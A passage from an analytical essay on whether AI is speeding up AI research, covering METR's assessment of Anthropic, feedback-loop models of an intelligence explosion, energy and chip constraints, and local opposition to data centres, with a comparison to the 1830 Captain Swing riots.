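Anthropic's staff report a far bigger change. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

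METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into answering. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing its sample size and question framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises more basic questions about a survey from the spring, such as what the company had asked and how long people spent answering.

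People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers did a randomly chosen set of tasks with AI and the rest without. They believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. The tools have improved a lot since then, but researchers now have trouble repeating the trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

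Suppose, though, that the staff are exactly right. Their answers would still describe only their own work. If that work takes half the time of a research project and becomes 12 times faster, while experiments take the other half as before, the formula for the research cycle gives a speed-up of

1 / (0.5/12 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8.

So a true 12-fold gain for individuals would be compatible with METR's estimate for the whole company.

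Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, where merging means adding finished code to a shared program. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what this might mean for research, though some colleagues disagree with the analysis (Kwa, 2026). Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, their total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

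That figure barely changes with how well code substitutes for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding, so coding must have become about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code, and their output rises 2.75-fold. If it is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, so coding need only be about five times faster, and their output rises 2.91-fold.

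The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early trial, programmers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83 times as many. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the gain in researchers' output to about 2.1-fold. In Greenblatt's formula, with compute fixed, a 2.1-fold gain in labour makes research as a whole about 1.5 times as fast, and a 2.8-fold gain makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

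Some of the new code may also be close to useless. Kwa says that people at METR now produce things nobody would have written by hand, such as a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa still thinks researchers' output has probably more than doubled, with a best guess of 2.5 times. It could be higher, since AI must help at least a little with reading, planning and writing.

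### When a speed-up can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues use three quantities to analyze whether acceleration can sustain itself. R is the total research effort from people, AI models and experiments. C is the capability of the best models, and A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. Research raises efficiency, efficiency raises capability, and more capable models add to research effort.

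The earlier equation for self-improving software, with R in place of the number of AI researchers, is

Ȧ/A = c · R^λ · A^(−β).

Now suppose that A rises by 1 percent while staff and chips stay the same. Because of diminishing returns, further improvement gets harder, and growth slows by β percent. But C rises by some percentage, call it e_C. For each percent that C rises, R rises by e_R percent, so R rises by e_R · e_C percent in all. That speeds growth up by λ · e_R · e_C percent. Growth therefore accelerates if

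(λ/β) · e_R · e_C > 1.

Here λ/β is the return to research, e_R is the response of research effort to capability, and e_C is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. In the earlier, simpler model, a given percentage gain in efficiency increased the number of researchers by the same percentage, so e_R · e_C was 1 and the condition reduced to λ > β.

The return to research, λ/β, can be estimated from past growth rates. When growth is steady, rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to have tripled every year. They assume that effort tripled too, because staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's AI chips about 3.3-fold. This gives a return to research of 1.

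To estimate how capability responds to more compute, they define C so that each point on the Epoch index multiplies it by the same amount. Across past models, ten times the training compute went with about 15 more points, which makes e_C about 6.5 on this scale. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, but evidence that some algorithms work best in large models makes this doubtful.

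With these values, the condition is

1 · e_R · 6.5 > 1,

so e_R must be above 0.15. Each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. The same result follows from thinking in doublings. If the return to research is 1, every doubling of efficiency has to bring a doubling of research effort, or progress slows. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and 4.5 increases of roughly 15 percent come to about a doubling.

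Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9 percent per point, which makes the whole loop a little under 0.6 times as strong as it needs to be.

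The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the kind of survey described above and concerns people's output rather than total research effort. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain in labour would produce a 2.1-fold gain in research, which is about 5 percent per point and a loop of 0.3.

The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly progress in algorithms that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues found the lowest figure for small models, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated the highest for all stages of training together. If research effort still triples every year, the threshold changes as follows.

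| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Response of effort needed (e_R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 0.15 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.07 |

If progress were tenfold, the observed 0.09 would already be enough. The choice of historical growth rate can therefore determine the answer, regardless of what AI is doing in the laboratory. Effort may also have grown more than threefold recently, as companies put far more compute into running coding models. That would lower the return and raise the threshold again.

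The response of effort is unlikely to stay at 9 percent. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because those early models could hardly help at all. Anthropic has also compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

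Acceleration could also start and then stop, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that stage need almost no compute, training would still need about half as much as before, and the loop would stall until AI could improve the other stage. Some parts of training also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

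Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up everything else. AI can accelerate its own development using only the skills that improve AI, and those might advance rapidly while others hardly change. This could still produce a good deal of new mathematics, but it would be less useful to a company that wants AI to run a factory.

### What the METR data change

Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate in September, before METR's assessment. The later data suggest that the loop is now strong enough to matter, but don't show that it has reached the threshold.

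A loop that is too weak to sustain itself still makes progress faster. Write s for the product of the three terms. If new chips raise the index by one point, the better models eventually help researchers to gain another s points. Those gains lead to s² more, then s³, and so on. If s is below 1, the total is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s).

If chips and staff grow steadily, the overall pace of progress settles at 1/(1 − s) times what it would have been without help from AI. A 1.9-fold speed-up corresponds to an s of about 0.47, roughly half the strength at which the loop would run away. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to values between 0.23 and 0.67. For AI progress to be 60 times as fast without running away, s would have to be about 0.98.

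This calculation assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up and that its effects have had time to build up. The true value of s is lower if other things caused some of the speed-up, and higher if last year's better models haven't yet had their full effect on research. The latter seems quite likely, given how recently Anthropic trained its newest models.

The staff polls allow a separate, rough estimate. Reported gains rose from fourfold in March to 12-fold in October, while the trend line in METR's graph, which rises by 29 points a year, would have risen about 17 points over those seven months. A threefold increase over 17 points is about 7 percent per point, slightly less than the earlier 9 percent. The polls were informal and may have asked different questions, but they give no sign that the response of effort has risen above 15 percent per point.

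More time would help most, because a year of data from a handful of models is too little to show a second bend in Anthropic's scores. If s is near a half and stays there, the scores should settle on a line about twice as steep as the old one. If s is above 1, the line should keep getting steeper, even if chips and staff stop growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, so the next bend could be harder to see than the last.

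Ajeya Cotra, who had read METR's public report but not the full one, says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For it to compound, each speed-up must bring the next one, which again requires s to reach about 1. One doubling of the pace doesn't establish that the acceleration compounds, though it should shift the view of anyone who expected no effect. Thezvi notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

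### Why the forecasts differ so much

Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, which puts s between 0.1 and 0.2. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that better software would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten.

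The forecasts start from different situations, so they are less opposed than they sound. Naam describes the loop as it works now, with people still choosing the experiments. Davidson and Houlden start from the point when AI can do all AI research by itself, and they don't say that this has happened.

Their forecast is also more demanding than the word "years" suggests. A normal year of AI progress includes growth in compute, and they ask how much of that progress could come from better software alone. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency triples each year, three years of progress amount to a 2,500-fold gain. Software would have to improve seven times as fast as usual to achieve that in one year, and about 24 times as fast to achieve ten years of progress in one year.

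A second way of estimating e_R shows how far apart the two starting points are. Cunningham and colleagues suggest multiplying two numbers. One is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, since a sensible company spends more on whatever adds most to its research. The other measures how much better models increase the effective size of the AI workforce, and older estimates put it between 0.15 and 0.3. With a return to research of 1 and a response of capability of 6.5, the loop then depends on the share of spending in this way:

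| Share of research spending on AI labour | Strength of the loop (s) | Eventual speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| 30% | 0.3 to 0.6 | 1.4 to 2.4 times |
| 50% | 0.5 to 1 | 2 to 40 times |
| 100% | 1 to 2 | little or no limit |

No AI company has published its share. If the share is 10 percent, the calculation gives almost exactly Naam's result, which he reached by a different method. His figure is harder to reconcile with METR's assessment, because a loop of 0.1 or 0.2 would speed up progress by at most about a quarter. Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records and METR's comes from Anthropic, so the two results may differ because the companies do. Or AI may have caused less of Anthropic's speed-up than METR thinks, as Tadepalli argues.

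When AI replaces the human researchers, the money spent on them can go to AI labour, but experiments still need chips. Labour has a weight of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula, so a fully automated laboratory would have a loop of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. That is close enough to the threshold that the return to research determines whether the loop crosses it. Davidson and Houlden use returns from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2, which largely explains their wide range of outcomes. They also assume that replacing people would make software progress two to 32 times faster before any feedback. If this first jump were large enough, three years of progress could fit into one even if the pace then fell.

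Crowding also weakens the feedback loop. If the elasticity of about 0.1 between tokens and experiments at OpenAI holds for research as a whole, doubling AI labour raises research output by only 7 percent instead of doubling it, which makes the loop ten times weaker. This alone could explain the gap between a runaway process and Naam's estimate. However, OpenAI's figure may not apply to a laboratory without people, because some of the extra tokens may have produced work that was waiting for a person to read it.

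The need to run experiments could weaken the loop in a similar way. If compute and research labour are complements, extra AI labour adds less as it becomes abundant. The weight of 0.55 would then shrink as AI labour grows, while the optimists' case depends on it staying constant.

Other forecasters were more cautious than Davidson and Houlden about the near future. In a METR study in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that growth in effective compute, which combines better algorithms with more chips, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 8 percent. Both groups made their forecasts before Anthropic's acceleration began, and METR now thinks a threefold speed-up at one company is within the range of error.

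The stage between today's research loop and a fully automated one is hard to predict from either. By the formula for the research cycle, most of the possible gain depends on automating the last few tasks, which may be the hardest. People at Anthropic told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people. As McCandlish summarizes METR's findings, AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

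## Energy, chips and construction time

If AI can do all of a researcher's job, a laboratory will need more chips and electricity, instead of more graduates, to expand its research. Its growth will then depend on how quickly people can build data centres, power stations and chip factories.

### What a machine researcher uses

If each copy of a research model keeps one high-end chip busy, and each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of server and cooling power, a million copies need one gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives nearly the same ratio for very large data centres, at more than one GW for over a million chips.

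The earlier estimate of how many copies a company could run leads to a similar figure. A computer cluster that trains a model in 100 days could then run about 350,000 copies of it. If it were the size of xAI's Colossus cluster, which draws about 300 megawatts, each copy would need about 0.86 kilowatts. If practical losses cut the number of copies tenfold, each would need about 8.6 kilowatts.

The total also depends on how fast the copies run, how efficient they are and how many experiments they do:

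power = N · p · v / (e · s).

Here N is the number of copies and p is the power one copy needs today. Each copy runs v times as fast, models and chips are e times as efficient, and a share s of the laboratory's computing goes on thinking, with the rest on experiments. For a million copies at one kilowatt each:

| Speed (v) | Efficiency (e) | Share spent on thinking (s) | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
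| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 GW |
| 1 | 1 | 55% | 1.8 GW |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10 GW |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 10 GW |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 GW |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 100 GW |

The 55 percent is the weight of labour in Greenblatt's formula. Faster copies would probably need more power than the table shows, because a chip does the most work per watt when it serves many copies at once, and running each copy faster means serving fewer of them.

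Efficiency changes fastest. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a copy that needs a kilowatt today would need ten watts in two years. But companies have used much of the saving for harder work, and tasks for agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres still rose by 50 percent in 2025.

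A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-kilowatt copy uses as much power as 50 brains. But by the earlier conversion of tokens into thought, a copy writing 50 tokens a second does 66 years of a researcher's thinking in a calendar year. It therefore uses about 130 kilowatt-hours per research year, compared with 175 for a brain, which also has to run at night and at weekends. If only one token in ten is useful, the copy needs about 1,300. An average American accounts for far more, about 80,000 kilowatt-hours a year of energy of all kinds.

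Electricity is also a minor part of the cost. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, running a copy takes less than $900 of electricity a year, and the 10,000 agents that solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem would have used about $88,000 of electricity over 88 hours. The equipment costs far more. IEA (2026) estimates that a leading AI data centre can cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so one large enough to run a million copies would cost $40 billion to $50 billion.

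### How much can run and how fast it can grow

The world already generates enough electricity for a very large machine workforce. One gigawatt running all year is 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh), about 0.03 percent of the 28,600 TWh the world used in 2025, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centres used 485 TWh that year.

Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the agency's newest figures, from November. The IEA expects data centres to use 1,000 TWh in 2030, slightly more than the 950 TWh it forecast in April. It also tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres, whose capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September and should reach about 50 GW when complete. At one kilowatt each, 17 GW could run 17 million AI researchers, more than the roughly ten million people who do research full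 time, but only if the companies used none of it to serve customers.

Growth is harder to sustain. If manufacturers can deliver at most 25 GW of AI servers a year, a total that starts at 25 GW doubles in one year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that four. The total can keep doubling at a steady pace only if annual production keeps doubling too.

The 25 GW figure is an estimate of what current production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, can support each year through 2027. The leading systems held less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and should hold over 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'.

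Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Part of this growth comes from better chips. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their total computing power doubled. The IEA expects the number of AI chips shipped each year to rise only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, so most of the growth in computing power would have to come from better chips.

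### Waiting times

The table combines estimates from IEA and Epoch AI of how long companies wait for what they need.

| What a company needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Rented chips, up to low thousands | days |
| Tens of thousands of its own chips | 6 months |
| A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| More capacity at an existing chip factory | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | 2 to 5 years |
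| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| A grid connection | up to 5 to 10 years in many places |

The IEA estimates that a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, while Epoch AI estimates four or five years for a leading-edge plant, including permits. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives two to three years for a data centre. Some builders are much faster; xAI had its Colossus data centre running in 122 days.

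The queue to connect to the grid is longest where developers most want to build. In December 2024, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests from large users for 63 GW, about three-quarters of it for data centres. By January 2026 it had requests for more than 230 GW, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85 GW, though many of these projects will never be built.

Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects, including power plants, batteries and data centres, are waiting to connect to the grid. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better equipment and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 GW of these projects in the near term. Much of the delay therefore comes from how people run the grid, which they could change faster than they could build new lines.

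Some companies plan to avoid the queue by generating their own power. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports plans for about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to American data centres, nearly as much gas capacity as the European Union has. In April the IEA expected only 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas plants to power data centres worldwide by 2030. A data centre with its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses, and there is also a waiting list for turbines.

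Supply can grow despite a long wait if somebody places the orders early enough, but it can't respond quickly to a surprise. If a laboratory automated its research in January and wanted ten times as many chips, most of what it could get over the next two years would come from orders already placed. A speed-up within months would have to come from better software or from chips moved from other work.

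### What slower growth in compute would do

Epoch AI expects the growth of compute to slow, even if demand stays strong, because larger projects have longer lead times between planning and use. Investors don't know what the next large data centre will earn, so they prefer to expand about tenfold and see the results before deciding whether to continue. Each tenfold increase also adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the forecast. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would have arrived around 2030, but allowing for longer lead times moves the date to about 2035.

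Spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Neither company can keep growing faster than the world's chip supply. If a company with a tenth of all new chips expanded fourfold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, it would need every new chip in the world within five years.

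Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown would delay AI itself. They measured ability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency follows the earlier equation for research effort, with experimental compute as the only input, so in the long run it grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the horizon grows at the rate

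γ · (1 + λ/β) · g,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises with 1 percent more training compute. Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family were trained with the same methods. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, with some sign of smaller gains for the largest models. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

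They then used OpenAI's projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. Models would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent success rate seven years later than the trend suggests. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. For example, if growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives one year late and one due in 2033 arrives five years late.

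The forecast can't count as evidence against a runaway loop, because it assumes there isn't one. Its equation for efficiency contains no researchers, human or artificial, so in the model better AI can't speed up the search for better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues say this. The model also fits the past year's speed-up at Anthropic poorly, because METR doesn't think faster growth in training compute caused it. Faster growth in experimental compute, which Tadepalli emphasises, might reconcile the model with the speed-up.

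### Who pays

The biggest cloud companies plan $715 billion of capital spending in 2026, 75 percent more than the year before. According to the IEA, this will use almost all the cash their businesses generate, so they increasingly have to borrow.

If their spending kept growing by 75 percent a year, it would pass $11 trillion in 2031, about a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. By 2033 it would exceed the world's current total annual investment. The IEA doesn't expect this. It estimates that spending on all data centres will total $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030, an average of $780 billion a year, which is only slightly more than those few companies plan to spend in 2026.

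Cunningham and colleagues say that AI investment might "run out of GDP", meaning productivity wouldn't grow fast enough to pay for it. They also describe a feedback loop that could prevent this, in which better AI makes the economy more productive and the extra output pays for more compute.

The evidence for that loop is thin so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three. The same gain worldwide would add about $1 trillion a year. Even if AI companies kept all of that, it would cover the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 but not in 2027 if spending grew by another 75 percent.

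Investors can pay in advance if they expect much larger gains later, as they do now. Growth in compute then depends on their confidence, which has already wavered. By February 2026, the newer companies that rent out AI chips had lost almost all the market value they had gained since March 2025.

### Three feedback loops

The argument against a lasting slowdown is that AI would help remove these limits. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways this could happen: AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the robots that build chip factories.

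| Loop | Work AI must take over | Time for one round | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | about 3 months | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | research at chip designers and equipment makers | many months | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | building and running chip factories | years | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

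Each loop takes longer than the one before because it involves more physical work. New software needs only a training run. A new chip design requires changes to a factory, which then has to make enough chips to matter. Increasing production requires new factories and everything that goes into them. If each round doubled compute, compute would grow 16-fold a year with three-month rounds but only 19 percent a year with four-year rounds.

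Forethought also expects AI to take over the work in this order. AI laboratories can record their own staff at work, but chip-making skill is harder to collect, as Reed argued, and testing it requires physical experiments. Chip production needs capable robots as well.

The slowest loop, in which robots build more factories, is the most likely to keep accelerating, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories without any new ideas, as long as they have the materials. In chip technology, each doubling of research has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, which matches the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for chip density. The evidence is weakest for software. Forethought ignored human obstacles such as regulation when estimating the probabilities for all three loops.

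A lot therefore depends on whether rapid software progress can speed up chip production and construction. In Forethought's fastest scenario, software becomes at least a million times better within months, and the resulting AI finds much quicker ways to make chips. In a less steady scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and stalls, and further progress then depends on better hardware. Epoch AI agrees that robots and better planning might shorten construction, but calls this very speculative. Chip-making machines now take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and AI would also have to speed up their manufacturers.

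### Solar power that doubles in weeks

More chips need more power, which robots could supply by building Binder's minimal solar power system. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, his estimate of how fast the system could double starts from the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy used to build it. Today's solar panels take about a year, mostly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. If the system has to double within months, panels that last a year are good enough.

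Binder's panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and rolls out over the ground, held down by steel staples. It delivers about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night at a sunny site, so a gigawatt for a million researchers would need about 25 square kilometres of film before losses. Building the system, including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, takes about 0.9 million joules for each watt it delivers. The system delivers that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days.

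The factories that make the panels also take energy to build. In a fast-growing economy most of them are new, so they have had little time to repay it. If g is the daily growth rate, Binder's limit for this design is

10.4 · g + 154 · g² = 1,

where the second term is the cost of the factories. The solution is about 0.054, or 5.4 percent a day.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
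|---|---|
| Panels, batteries and power line | 7 days |
| The same, plus factories | 13 days |
| The same, plus time to process materials and build the factories | 16 days |

Even with delays of up to twelve days at every step of the supply chain, the doubling time would be about a month or less.

The engineering assumptions are optimistic, but most don't look impossible. The solar cells use two layers of perovskite, which has worked well in laboratories but which nobody yet uses this way on a large scale. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Binder says a simpler catalyst would reduce efficiency only slightly. Caesium and iodine reserves run short at about 100 terawatts, some 30 times the world's present average electricity use.

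The factories are harder to judge. For each step, Binder had an AI model design the lightest plant that would last a year. For most of the biggest plants, the present-day equivalent takes one to six times as much energy to build, relative to what it processes. For the trucks that make the final deliveries, it takes 19 times as much. The design also relies on factories being close together, hardly any waiting between steps and plenty of robots from the start.

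The result is an upper limit for power alone. Chips, robots and machine tools have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could hold growth back more. In his model of an automated economy running today's factories at emergency rates, output doubles in about seven months at best. Making energy free shortens that only to about five and a half months.

Such an economy would first have to be built. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast it could grow with the production methods of 2017, using US data on what 402 industries buy from one another. By this estimate, its output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. It could grow this fast because it would reinvest nearly all its output in more machines, whereas people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time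 would be closer to two years. A forum user who shared Forethought's interview with Binder objected that his work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

The start would be slower still, because robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce today. If AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived now, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time, and two more to double again.

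## Public order, consent and law

These growth estimates leave out people who might object. Forethought deliberately ignored regulation and other human obstacles, and Binder calculated what robots could build, which may be far more than landowners and governments would allow.

A laboratory run by machines would still depend on the society around it. People have to approve and guard its buildings, the grid has to deliver power day and night, and the chips have to cross several borders. The work would also happen in fewer places than human research. The IEA tracks only 93 purpose-built AI data centres, while human researchers work in many thousands of universities, hospitals and companies.

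A severe chip shortage has set Chinese AI back by about a year at most. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. On past trends, that should put American models about 13 months ahead, but Chinese models trail by about seven months, partly because Chinese companies train on the output of American models. A year's delay matters in a race but is short compared with the decades that generational learning takes.

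### Local refusal

Data centres are the part of AI research that neighbours can see, and Americans have become effective at blocking or delaying them. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $156 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that active opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026.

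State politicians filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year and proposed moratoriums in 14 states, with support from both parties. Maine came within one House vote of the first statewide ban.

The 2026 total doesn't separate cancelled projects from delayed ones, but an earlier Data Center Watch report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, does. It found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects over two years and delayed another $46 billion. If the same 28 percent of the total was blocked in early 2026, opponents stopped about $37 billion of projects outright.

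Most opponents of data centres worry about higher electricity bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. One resident quoted by Fortune complained that developers leave the utility's customers to pay for new infrastructure. Fear of AI itself came later. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how, in the late summer of 2026, anger about data centres merged with worries about uncontrolled AI agents.

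At the IEA's figure of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, $130 billion would buy about 3 GW, enough for three million AI researchers at one kilowatt each. A year at that rate would affect nearly 12 GW, almost half the AI server capacity that memory makers can currently support each year. The real loss is probably smaller, because developers propose more sites than they expect to build and many delayed projects will go ahead. But some of the project values may leave out the chips, in which case $130 billion represents more than 3 GW.

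When a council rejects a data centre, it also takes a year or two for the decision to affect how much compute is available. Chips already in place keep running, so local opposition could do little to stop a burst of software progress lasting a few months.

### Threshing machines and riots

In August 1830, rural workers in England began burning property and breaking threshing machines, which separated grain from chaff, in what became known as the Captain Swing riots. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how much of the unrest the machines had caused. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines listed in farm surveys, and compared the locations with records of about 3,000 riots across 9,674 parishes.

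Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one. This gap could be misleading, since farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked at soil, which should have affected unrest only through its effect on the use of machines. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and heavy clay made wheat harder to grow. Before 1830, parishes with heavy soil had been as peaceful as others.

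After adjusting for other differences, they found that a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If machines explain the whole difference, each recorded machine caused

0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots.

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too high to take literally. The records contain about 600 machines, which at that rate would account for 3,800 riots, more than happened. At the low end of the error range, about three riots per machine, machines would still account for roughly six in ten riots. The records also miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had published advertisements mentioning one. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, the effect per actual machine would be about 0.7 riots.

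A poor harvest and the loss of common land where many labourers had kept animals also contributed to the unrest. Voth told the American Economic Association that unrest is like a wildfire, because somebody will always throw a match but "the forest has to be dry". Other jobs helped to prevent riots. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half.

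Recent violence has been far smaller in scale. In June 2025, people at protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles set fire to several Waymo driverless taxis, although AI was not their main grievance. In April 2026, police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

The comparison with 1830 has limits. Threshing had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and the machines eliminated that income across whole districts within a few years, whereas most executives still report no effect of AI on employment. Rioters could also reach the threshing machines on foot, but AI models run in guarded buildings that may be in another country.

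AI could be worse in one respect, though, because displaced workers might have fewer other jobs to move to. In 1830, farm workers near a town could move to a factory, which seems to have limited unrest. If AI learned to do most office jobs within a few years, the people who lost them would also have to compete with it for many of the alternatives.

Soldiers put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. An abstract of the 2017 working paper *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting then slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published paper doesn't repeat this result, which is therefore weak evidence that unrest can hold back technology for a generation.

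### Attacks on infrastructure

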